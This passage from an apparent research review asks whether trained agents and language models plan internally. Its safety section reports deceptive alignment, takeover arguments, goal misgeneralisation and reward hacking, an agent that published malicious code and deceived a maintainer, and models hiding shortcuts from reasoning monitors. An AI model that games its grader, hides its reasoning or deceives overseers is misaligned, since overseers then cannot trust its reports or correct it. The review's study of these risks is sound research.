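The researchers also compared the repeated network, run for ten passes, with two networks that use each layer only once. The small one has about as many parameters as the repeated network. The large one, a ResNet, has about five times as many and does about twice as much computation. The table gives success rates on the training tasks.

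| Task | Ten passes | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boxes, neighbouring quarters | 99.7% | 99.7% | 60.5% |
| Four boxes, neighbouring quarters | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

They then tested the networks on tasks that required more moves than any in training. For example, agents trained to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the opposite quarter. The repeated network did better than the small network on all of these tasks and better than the large one on four.

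The amount of computation alone cannot explain these results, because the large network computed more and usually did worse. Reusing the same weights seems to suit puzzles that need the same operation many times. The design of the repeated block also matters, since extra passes helped much less when the researchers repeated a ResNet block instead. Comparing one, five and ten passes of the same network therefore gives better evidence for the value of time than comparing it with larger networks.

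Ghugare and colleagues also tested whether the extra passes help because the agent explores better and collects more useful data. They let an agent with one pass collect the data, then trained a second agent, with five passes, on exactly those data. The second agent did far better than the first, so most of the benefit came from what the network could compute rather than from better data.

None of these experiments decoded a plan, so unlike the studies of the Sokoban network, they don't connect the gain from extra steps to planning.

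### What each result assumes about capacity

Ghugare and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Hanna and Corrado. They say the earlier paper argues that extra computation helps mainly by letting a policy use what it learned in pretraining on many tasks. Their own theorem requires no pretraining, and they trained their networks from scratch.

The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent can do in one step. Hanna and Corrado allow the policy to be any mapping from states and thoughts to actions, so it can always skip a thought and take the action that would have followed. A policy with limited time per step may need the thought to work out that action, so the argument that thinking is a waste no longer holds. Hanna and Corrado leave the study of agents with limited capacity to future work.

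Their addition test illustrates the difference. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ordered lists of five. An agent with unlimited capacity could learn the answer to every list and would lose time by writing down partial sums. A real language model can't store that many answers, and the models in the test rarely found the total in a single step. Their calculation includes the partial sums, and more training would not necessarily remove the need for them.

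The two papers also differ in whether the agent chooses when to think. In the thought-action model, the agent has to choose a thought over an action, and it learns to do so only if the thought already leads to a useful result, which is why the starting policy matters so much. Ghugare and colleagues fix the number of passes in advance, with no reward penalty, so their agent doesn't have to learn that thinking is worthwhile, only how to use the passes well.

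Capacity also matters for the theorem on world models. The table agent can handle the limited set of goals in the proof, but not every goal that the theorem's definition covers. With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and any set of them can serve as a subgoal. That makes about $10^{30}$ possible subgoals, even before counting sequences of them. A table covering them all would be too large to store. The environment has at most 500 nonzero transition probabilities, because each action in a state has at most five possible results, so storing those and working out actions when a goal arrives takes far less memory.

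This is probably the best theoretical argument that general agents will plan, and it is consistent with Branwen's view that varied tasks favour planning, but it is not a proof. An agent that is allowed some failures might combine stored routes by simple rules, which is something between using a table and planning. Working out the best action may also take more time than the agent has. Even if planning were the only compact solution, a theorem about the best policy of a given size would not guarantee that policy gradients, evolution or imitation would find that policy.

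## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers have analysed the Sokoban agent down to its individual weights, but no published study seems to have looked for plans inside Decision Transformer. The table below therefore marks what nobody has tested. Recurrent agents and language models have two rows each because the evidence differs within each group.

| Agent | Represents future actions | Evaluates alternatives | Acts on the result | Gains from extra computation | Strength of evidence |
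|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero with its search | Yes | Yes, by predicted return | Yes | Yes in Go, little in Atari; very long searches can hurt | Conclusive, because programmers wrote the search |
| Leela's network without search | Yes | Some signs, no known mechanism | Yes in puzzles it solves, often overridden in others | Not tested | Strong for look-ahead, weak for evaluation |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, as a map of routes | Partly: drops blocked routes, does not compare returns | Yes | Yes, modestly | Strong: probes, interventions and weights |
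| Decision Transformer | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None on internal planning |
| Recurrent network on the two-step task | Not tested | Not shown, since a habit gives the same choices | Not tested | Not tested | Weak |
| Recurrent agent that imagines routes in mazes | Yes | Partly: checks whether a route reaches the goal | Yes | Indirect: it learned to spend time on imagining | Strong, but programmers supplied most of the procedure |
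| Language models, written plans | Yes, in text | Yes, in text | Not established in general | Longer answers go with higher accuracy, but other causes are possible | Good for the text, weaker for its influence |
| Language models, internal plans | Yes, usually a few words ahead | Not shown | Yes for single words such as "an", disputed for rhymes | Not tested | Good for short look-ahead |

The evidence is weakest on plan evaluation. Among the networks that learned to look ahead internally, only the Sokoban agent has a known mechanism for rejecting a bad plan.

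The blanks for Decision Transformer are not evidence that it doesn't plan. It takes bad gambles, but so would a network that looked ahead along only one future in which the gamble pays off.

### Three meanings of convergence

The agents in the table differ in task and network as well as training method, so the table alone cannot show what effect the training method has. The term "convergence" is also ambiguous, since agents could converge on the same behaviour, the same information about the world, or the same procedure for choosing actions.

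On the grid with one gap, a planner and a good heuristic both reach X in six moves, so they behave alike. If both represent the position of the gap, they also share that information. But the planner simulates moves and the heuristic doesn't, so their procedures differ. Several studies compare agents on the same task, and their results differ for behaviour, information and procedure.

### Behaviour after short and long training

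Guez and colleagues trained several networks on Sokoban and measured the share of new levels that each could solve.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, the Sokoban agent | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Agent that simulates futures with a world model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network with ordinary memory | 5% | 74% |
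| Network structured like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Network designed to imitate value iteration | 12% | 56% |

After 20 million steps, the DRC seems far ahead of the other networks. After a billion steps, the top three networks are within seven percentage points of each other, although the DRC still fails on only a quarter as many levels as the ResNet. This narrowing fits Branwen's expectation that differences shrink with enough training, but the two networks with structures borrowed from planning algorithms remain far behind. Such structures can help when they suit the task. In simple 32×32 mazes, the value-iteration network solves 80% after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC, and both solve nearly all of them after ten million.

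That comparison mostly varies the network. Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared training methods. Their agent collects apples from two patches, and its reward on the $n$th step in a patch is $30e^{-0.01n}$, so staying pays less and less. A rule from ecology, the marginal value theorem, gives the best length of stay as the $n$ that maximises

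$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 30\,e^{-0.01 i}}{x+n}$$

where $x$ is the number of squares between the patches. The best stay is about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart.

DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer, stayed for close to the best length of time on average, usually leaving slightly late. PPO, a policy gradient method, stayed far too long, and longest on the map where it should have left soonest. R2D2, a model-free method based on Q-learning, showed no sign of learning the task.

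Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to DreamerV2's ability to anticipate. But DreamerV2's policy doesn't use the world model when it acts, so the result is not evidence of planning at decision time. The agents also had only 1.5 million steps of training, and the researchers did not tune any method's settings. The methods clearly produced different behaviour after the same limited experience, but PPO might catch up with more training.

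### Three training methods on one path-finding problem

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Siwei Wang, Yifei Shen and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained a small transformer with one layer and one attention head to write a path from a given start to a given target through a random network of 100 nodes. They used about a fifth of the connected pairs for training, with ten random paths for each, and the rest for testing. The model first learned to imitate the training paths (supervised fine-tuning). They then continued its training with more imitation, policy gradient or Q-learning.

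They proved that imitation teaches the model to reproduce frequencies. If the model's prediction depends only on the target $i$ and the current node $j$, the best imitator gives the next node $k$ the probability

$$\frac{N_{ijk}}{\sum_{k'} N_{ijk'}}$$

where $N_{ijk}$ counts how often recorded paths to $i$ went from $j$ to $k$. If no recorded path to $i$ passed through $j$, the training data don't determine the answer at all. Suppose one recording goes from J to M and another from M to G. A model at J with target G has no example to follow, which is the same difficulty that Decision Transformer has in joining two recordings.

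Policy gradient can fill this gap through exploration. If a valid path earns a reward of 1, any other path earns 0 and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy gradient loss equals the imitation loss on the valid paths the model has just written. If the model happens to write J, M, G, it trains on that path from then on. In the experiment, further imitation steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while policy gradient raised it.

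*CARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning beats imitation on planning benchmarks for language models. It suggests that the reference answers used for imitation leave out the reasoning and give only one of several valid plans, so the model may memorise that plan.

Policy gradient also made the model's answers less varied. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of different valid paths it found in 100 attempts kept falling until it wrote only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs then declined too.

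Rewarding correct answers does not keep equally good answers equally likely. Suppose nodes A and B are both correct and each has a probability of 50%. The model samples A, gets a reward, and A's probability rises to 60%. A reward for B would now cause a larger change than another reward for A, but the model samples B less often. These two effects cancel on average in log-odds, so the probabilities drift at random instead of returning to 50%, and B can become so unlikely that the model almost never tries it.

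This drift continues even after accuracy is perfect because every valid path in the analysis earns the full reward of 1. GRPO instead subtracts the group's average reward, so the drift stops once every answer to a question is correct. The theorem may therefore overstate the problem for language models trained with GRPO. Still, the theorem fits the finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. In the path-finding experiment, a penalty for moving away from the original model preserved more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

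Q-learning treats the model's score for each next node as an estimate of the return. When only complete valid paths earned a reward, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the update for an intermediate step doesn't register whether the connection exists. Siwei Wang and colleagues then gave +1 for reaching the target and −1 for any step along a connection that doesn't exist. For a next node $k$ other than the target, the score now converged to

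$$A_{jk} + R_{ik} - 1$$

where $A_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ connects to $k$, and $R_{ik}$ is 1 if the target $i$ can be reached from $k$. Both are otherwise 0. Every correct next node gets the same score of 1, so the model keeps its variety. It matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did much better on new ones. But the comparison favours Q-learning, which received feedback on every step, while policy gradient learned only whether the whole path was valid.

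None of these models seems to meet all three conditions for planning. Their attention patterns show that they rely mainly on the current node and the target, whichever method trained them. The formula for Q-learning amounts to looking up whether a connection exists and whether it leads towards the target, and a one-layer network has little capacity for anything else.

The models trained by the three methods therefore probably use the same kind of procedure but store different information. In a version based on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, the imitator learned some rare moves poorly even though every move appeared in its training data. The models trained by the two reinforcement learning methods learned the possible moves better.

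### Predicting an agent's next moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents by how much their internal states reveal about what they will do. They trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps each:

- MuZero, which uses its built-in tree search;
- Thinker, which has a world model and learns for itself how to plan with it;
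- the DRC, which they class as planning implicitly;
- a convolutional network without memory, trained with the policy gradient method IMPALA, which they class as non-planning.

The researchers then trained a separate network to predict each agent's next five actions from the board and the current action. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. In the inner-state method, the predictor also received part of the agent's computation. This was the simulated path the search had visited most for MuZero, all the imagined paths for Thinker, and the activations for DRC and IMPALA. In the simulation method, the researchers ran the DRC or IMPALA agent for five steps in a learned world model and gave the predictor the result.

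With 50,000 training examples, access to the simulated path raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. If errors were equally likely at every step, this would be a rise from 83% to 97% per action. Some errors remain, partly because MuZero searches again before each move and may then select a different path. The gain for Thinker was similar, but access to activations helped only moderately for the DRC and IMPALA.

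If the DRC plans and IMPALA doesn't, one might expect the DRC's activations to help more. But this DRC had only a tenth as much training as the one in which Bush and colleagues decoded plans. The "non-planning" IMPALA agent may also plan, since Bush and colleagues later found signs of planning in a larger ResNet agent built from similar blocks. Alternatively, the activations may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

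The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Access to the plans greatly improved this prediction for MuZero and Thinker, but access to activations did not improve it for the DRC or IMPALA. The colour has no effect on reward, so the DRC and IMPALA probably discard it. MuZero's and Thinker's world models retained it because the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole picture.

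Simulation predicted the actions of the DRC and IMPALA even more accurately than plans predicted those of MuZero and Thinker, because the learned world model was nearly perfect. In three separate tests, Chung and colleagues then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the world model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

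Agents seem to converge on some of the information that matters for reward. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites evidence that navigation agents trained without a world model develop internal maps. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies such knowledge only for agents that can reach many different goals. Neither result implies that agents will converge on information their tasks never require.

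### Different procedures for the same rhyme

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B the line about a carrot that Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed with "rabbit". Gemma also completed the rhyme, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers say that a model plans a later word if one of its features promotes that word in advance, and suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text. Gemma had no such feature in this couplet. Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma apparently improvised the rhyme, while Haiku had planned it.

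The same Gemma model did look ahead in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of values by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Before the model wrote a comma, a feature promoted the "1" it would need later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Gemma switched between looking ahead and improvising even within a single program.

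The definition doesn't require evaluation, so these cases show look-ahead but not necessarily planning. The method also covers only features that influence the next word, so it could miss a plan that takes effect later.

Haiku and Gemma differ in size, data and training, and any of these could explain the difference. Nainani and colleagues also made a better-controlled comparison, between Gemma before and after instruction training. On tasks that the trained version solved, the base version did just as well on the improvised parts but worse on the parts that involved look-ahead. It still looked ahead, but less effectively, so instruction training seems to have refined an existing ability.

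Convergence on one procedure has the least support of the three meanings. MuZero searches forwards and averages predicted returns, while the Sokoban agent builds routes from both ends and tends to keep the first one that works. Even if every agent in the table turned out to plan, they would not all use the same algorithm.

### Conditions that accompany planning

Enough computation before each action is the condition with the best experimental support. Guez and colleagues found that a network with nine different layers, each run once, did about as well in Sokoban as one with three layers run three times, although it learned more slowly at first. A network with one layer run nine times did worse, so the network needs enough different layers as well as enough computation steps.

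In one of their box-moving tasks, Ghugare and colleagues estimated how much return an agent would lose at different points in an episode if it used one pass instead of five for the next few steps. The loss was largest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as most boxes reached their places. Neither experiment tested for plans. The evidence for a link to planning comes from Bush and colleagues, who saw the decoded plan improve during extra computation.

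Experiments have also varied the skills an agent has beforehand. In Hanna and Corrado's gridworld, reinforcement learning succeeded only for pretrained agents, and much faster when they could output letters as thoughts. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 learned by imitation to write nearly perfect plans for problems like those in its training. A much smaller transformer trained from scratch and Meta's Llama 3 both struggled with the same data. The starting model clearly mattered, but prior skills may not explain the whole difference, because the models also differed in design and size. The Sokoban agent started from random weights, so planning does not always require prior skills.

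The evidence on varied situations is less direct. Guez and colleagues changed the number of training levels, but they measured success on new levels, not whether the agent had formed plans. The two-step task shows that a habit can be enough when there are few situations to learn. It would be easy to train several DRCs on different numbers of levels and run the same probes and interventions on each.

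The evidence so far shows only a correlation between irreversible mistakes and planning. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, a chess player cannot take back a move, and a language model cannot erase an "a" it has written. But the maze agent that imagined routes also planned, although a wrong step only wasted time. Ghugare and colleagues found that extra computation helped in two tasks where mistakes can be undone. In one, the agent can pick a box up again, and in the other, Lights Out, pressing a switch twice restores the board. A version of Sokoban in which the agent can pull boxes as well as push them would test whether irreversibility matters while changing little else.

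### Where researchers looked

These patterns partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Taufeeque and colleagues chose Sokoban because earlier researchers agreed that this type of network plans there. Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles that Leela's network solves, and Nainani and colleagues used the first 60 programming tasks that Gemma solved. Such choices make sense for studying how planning works, but they cannot show how often training produces it.

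Researchers can also miss plans by looking for the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues might have missed the Sokoban agent's plans if they had probed it only for an ordered list of actions. Du and Chung use the term "streetlight effect" for automated researchers' tendency to pursue questions that are easy to investigate. Human researchers may share it, since plans are easier to recognise on a grid, where one can draw them as arrows.

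A fairer survey would choose the agents and tasks before anyone knew whether they showed signs of planning, apply the same interventions to all of them, and report the failures. The IMPALA network in Sokoban and the PPO agent in the foraging task would be good candidates, because their respective studies treated them as non-planners without testing for a plan.

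## What this means for safety analysis

A safety analyst usually knows how an agent was trained long before anyone has examined its internals. Unless programmers wrote a search procedure into the agent, the training record doesn't settle whether it plans. Policy gradient training produced a planner in Sokoban, but it also produced a network whose choices on the two-step task are explained as well by habit as by planning. The record is more useful for establishing facts such as which behaviour earned reward, how far ahead rewards counted, how varied the tasks were and what the network could already do when reinforcement learning began.

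### Why planning matters

Suppose a program assigns parcels to vans and gets a reward of −1 for every late parcel. In training it could only assign vans. Its owners then connect it to the order system, where it can also cancel orders, and a cancelled parcel is never late. An agent that follows the rule "send the nearest free van" keeps assigning vans as before. A planner whose model covers the order system can work out that cancelling the ten hardest deliveries saves ten points, although nobody rewarded it for cancelling orders.

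A planner with a wrong goal will also pursue it in new situations. If it aims for few late parcels instead of satisfied customers, it will look for ways to keep late parcels down even in a new city with different roads and software. If a heuristic agent has a bad habit, such as cancelling every order to one awkward street, that habit does no harm in a city without that street.

Agents can do damage without planning. If the program had been able to cancel orders during training, policy gradient training would probably have reinforced chance cancellations into a habit, but the analyst could then have seen that habit in the training logs. A planner can cause harm that never appeared in training. How much depends on the accuracy of its model. MuZero's predictions were worst for actions the agent seldom took, and a planner with that weakness might never discover how much reward cancelling would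 bring.

### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that training can produce an explicit planner without anyone designing it to, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent searches for good networks. If the network it finds is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

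Part of their argument concerns where the searching takes place. Suppose training has a total amount of search $P$ to spend and must do well in $N$ different situations. It can spend $f(x)$ on finding a network that does an amount $x$ of search in each situation, and divide what is left among the situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

When there are few situations, training can work out good responses itself and store them in the network. As $N$ grows, training contributes less to each situation, and a network that searches becomes more worthwhile. If $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$ until the budget runs out, so ten times as many situations call for ten times as much search in the network. This agrees with Branwen's expectation that varied tasks favour planning. But the formula assumes that training can find a searching network with a known amount of effort, and much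 of the disagreement between Branwen and his opponents is about that assumption.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about two outcomes, which they call pseudo-alignment and deceptive alignment. In pseudo-alignment, a network pursues something that was only correlated with the training objective. In deceptive alignment, the network represents the fact that training could change its objective, and performs well during training so that it can pursue that objective later.

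Pseudo-alignment as a practical problem hardly requires planning, because a simple rule can also reliably produce the wrong outcome. Deceptive alignment requires much more, because the agent has to predict how its present behaviour will affect its later training, and prefer the result. The Sokoban agent, the clearest mesa-optimiser anyone has reverse-engineered, could not do this because it has no representation of its training.

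The argument about deception also depends on what the network is like before reward training. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, van Merwijk wrote that the argument makes no sense unless reward reinforces computations that already exist. A network with its own objective and some understanding of training must exist first, and training then strengthens it because it earns high reward. An analyst therefore has more reason to worry about a model already trained on a lot of text about machine learning than about one that starts from random weights.

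### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a different argument, starting from reward. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They include all long-horizon reinforcement learning and algorithms that imitate agents trained that way, but exclude algorithms that only imitate people.

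An agent that maximises reward over a long period has an incentive to secure its supply of reward. People can cut off that supply, so a sufficiently capable agent would do better if they lost that power. Cohen and colleagues think that safety tests cannot resolve the problem, because giving the agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, and a test without one reveals little about what the agent would do if it had the chance. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

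The argument holds for a program that searches for the highest predicted reward, provided the program's model includes the people and machines that supply the reward. Whether it also holds for a network trained by policy gradient depends on whether Turner or Branwen is right about what such networks pursue. The definition does not address this dispute because it classifies agents by the purpose of their algorithm rather than by what the network has learned.

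Capable behaviour alone doesn't show that an agent would attempt a takeover to control its reward. No agent practises a successful takeover during training, so training cannot have made it a habit. The agent would have to work out for itself that control over its reward is worth having. A language model might instead pick up the idea from text, since people have written about it at length, but it would still need to adapt the idea to circumstances nobody had described.

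The discount factor used in training is one clue to how far ahead an agent plans. With the factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ of its value, so the agent has practically no training incentive to prepare for it. With a factor of 0.9999, it counts for 90%. However, the discount factor describes only what training rewards, and an agent's plans may not reflect all of that. The Sokoban agent's plans don't encode the length of a route, although every extra step reduced its reward.

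### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by policy gradient on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Putting the coin in a random position in a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

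The agents remained capable but no longer pursued the intended goal. They did not need to plan to behave this way, since the rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour. A wrong goal can therefore carry over to new levels without planning, as long as the agent behaves capably. The rule is also easy to defeat. For example, it would fail on a level that ends on the left, where a planner trying to reach the end would turn round.

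The same study trained a network to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined what one such network did when the cheese could be anywhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby, and straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for path length. A planner seeking the cheese would have no use for straight-line distance, because it cannot move through walls.

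"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" identifies eleven channels in the network that track the position of the cheese, and shows that editing them can partly steer the network to other squares. The network is best described as having several goals, whose influence depends on the maze. An analyst who assumed a single goal and tested the network only on mazes with nearby cheese would have concluded that its goal was to reach the cheese.

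### Models that reason about their grader

Unlike these agents, language models can reason in writing about how someone will score them. Højmark and colleagues found this year that an OpenAI model increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward. OpenAI researchers report anecdotally in *CoT Monitoring* that as they scaled up reinforcement learning, their agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect ways to exploit the reward. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model also tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

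Establishing what such a model wants is harder. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* considers what OpenAI's model o3 was seeking late in its training and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Many researchers, when they first read the model's reasoning from that period, had concluded that it simply sought reward within the current episode, and found this reassuring. The paper's conclusion seems right, because a model that wants a high grade and a model that needs one to get something else could write the same sentences about the grader. They would differ only where a high grade no longer helped with the other aim.

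Learning to exploit rewards may also lead to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers at Anthropic reported this in 2025 for language models that had learned to exploit rewards in the company's coding environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training. The effect does not require planning, because training may have strengthened a general tendency to cheat, just as it strengthened running to the right in CoinRun.

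Other evidence points the opposite way and suggests that the starting model can matter a great deal. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to exploit rewards through reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen models learned to do it very slowly unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. In separate experiments that trained models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

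### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that people who tried to stop them would be powerless. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". For the next year alone, he said the risk was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

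One of Christiano's reasons is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his description of a safety test in which an agent based on Claude published malicious code to complete its task and then deceived the software's maintainer. Christiano presented the agent as weighing up what it might do about a human obstacle, which would count as written planning if its reasoning really took that form. Either way, the test is worrying because the agent used harmful means to pursue an ordinary task, though it does not establish whether the agent would seek power for its own sake.

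The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical, at least about the speed. In a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later that month, he gave about a 20% chance to an explosive improvement in AI before 2029 that would leave it more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they also disagreed about how well future systems would treat people, and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Erdil was not answering Christiano directly, and a 20% chance is hardly reassuring. If he is right, researchers would have more time to find out what models pursue, but the answer would be no more likely to be good.

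Good behaviour today is weaker evidence of good behaviour later if models behave differently under test. Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and Gibbs reports his conclusion that an evaluation may not give a full picture of what happens after release. Tests can also mislead when agents have no such awareness, as with the CoinRun agents, which looked well trained until someone moved the coin.

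### Whether the training method still matters

Turner thought that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm might affect what an agent values. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he suggested that broad training could favour thoughts about reward. If a model learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, training strengthens its skill at each task only when that task comes up, but could strengthen "do what brings reward" on every task. But the same training also favours simply doing the rewarded activities. He had not yet analysed how pretraining on text complicates this.

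On this account, the tasks and the starting network may matter more than the update rule. EleutherAI's trouble with Qwen fits this account, as does the Sokoban agent, which needed a suitable network as well as policy gradient. The training method still greatly affects what an analyst can inspect in practice.

| Agent | What is open to inspection | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in search with a known reward, such as MuZero | The reward rule, the simulated moves and their values | What the learned evaluator favours, and how accurate the model is |
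| Network with internal plans, such as the Sokoban agent | Activations, which someone must first decode | Whether the decoded plan is complete and decides the action |
| Language model that writes its plans | The text | Whether the text determines the action |
| Predictor conditioned on a good outcome | The request and the recorded data | How the network meets the request, and whose behaviour it predicts |

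MuZero is the easiest of these agents to interpret. Its search leaves a record of the futures it considered, and Chung and colleagues found that such a record makes the agent's next moves much easier to predict. Programmers can also change MuZero's aim, at least partly, by changing the reward rule. But the same search also makes MuZero the most certain of these agents to plan, so the argument by Cohen and colleagues applies directly to it.

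A network that plans internally may plan less thoroughly than a tree search, but its planning is harder to inspect. Researchers needed years of work on one small Sokoban network to find out how it plans. Even when a network's activations contain a correct plan, the network may not act on it. The chess network Leela, for example, has found correct solutions internally and then overridden them.

### A predictor instead of an agent

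*Conditioning Predictive Models* examines whether developers could avoid these problems by using a model that only predicts. Instead of training an agent to pursue a goal, they would ask the model what would follow a given description, such as what a careful group of scientists would write after ten years of work on a problem. Pretraining rewards the model for accurate prediction, not for changing the world. The paper also argues that prediction is a simple objective, so training on it may be less likely to produce a deceptive model than training on a complicated one. A predictor of human work also falls outside the class of agents that worries Cohen and colleagues.

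A return-conditioned model copies whatever went with a high return in its data, including luck. If it is asked for a good record, it likewise copies whatever went with good records, including failures to report. Suppose that of 1,000 recorded factory shifts, 700 had no accident, 200 had one that the staff reported and 100 had one that they did not. A request for a shift with no reported accident matches 800 shifts, and one in eight of these had an unreported accident. The model will therefore sometimes predict staff who conceal an accident, without having concealment as a goal.

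*Conditioning Predictive Models* is most concerned about requests for work that goes far beyond human ability, because the likeliest author of such work may be an AI system with aims of its own. Suppose the predictor believes that 1% of scientific papers in some future year come from such systems. A good paper, as good as one in ten by people, might be nine in ten of theirs. Asked for a good paper, the predictor gives an 8% chance to an AI author:

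$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} = 0.08$$

When the requested paper is of a quality that people reach once in 10,000 attempts and AI systems once in ten, the same calculation gives 91%. Modest requests are therefore safer, but they give up much of the benefit of a very capable predictor.

Predictions can also influence what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. A predictor may also have to plan internally, since Leela's network learned some look-ahead merely by copying a search. Planning to predict a planner is less dangerous than planning to achieve something, as long as nobody carries out the predicted actions. If a program carries them out, the whole system acts like the agent it predicts. For limited tasks with good human examples, conditioning seems safer than long-horizon reinforcement learning, but the advantage shrinks as the requests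 become more ambitious. If the predictor learns mainly from the output of agents trained by reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues would count it among the agents they want to prevent.

### Looking for plans with probes

If the training method doesn't show whether an agent plans, analysts have to examine the agent's internal computation. Hanna and Ameisen consider internal planning in language models a safety concern because a model could pursue a scheme without writing anything that would alert a monitor. The open models they studied seldom planned more than a few words ahead, but this ability grew with model size.

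A successful probe alone would not establish that a model has a harmful plan. An analyst should also ask for an intervention that tests whether changing the decoded plan changes the model's behaviour. When researchers changed the route they had decoded from the Sokoban agent, the agent followed the new route.

A failed probe is even weaker evidence. Researchers probing Sokoban agents knew to look for boxes and routes, but nobody has a comparable list of what a language model might plan.

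Richens and colleagues suggest that inspecting an agent could also provide the accurate environment model that several proposals for safe AI need to check the agent's plans before it acts. People may be unable to build such a model themselves when the agent understands its surroundings better than they do, but the theorem allows it to be recovered from the agent's choices if the agent is sufficiently capable. However, the theorem's guarantee is weakest for rare events, which include most disasters. The recovered model also describes what the agent's actions would do, so someone still has to find out what the agent is trying to achieve.

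### Reading the reasoning

Written plans are the most convenient evidence for an analyst because they need no decoding, but they are good evidence only while the model has no incentive to leave things out. In October 2026 Google published figures on how training can create that incentive. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (exploiting the grading instead of solving the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

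Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, but words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

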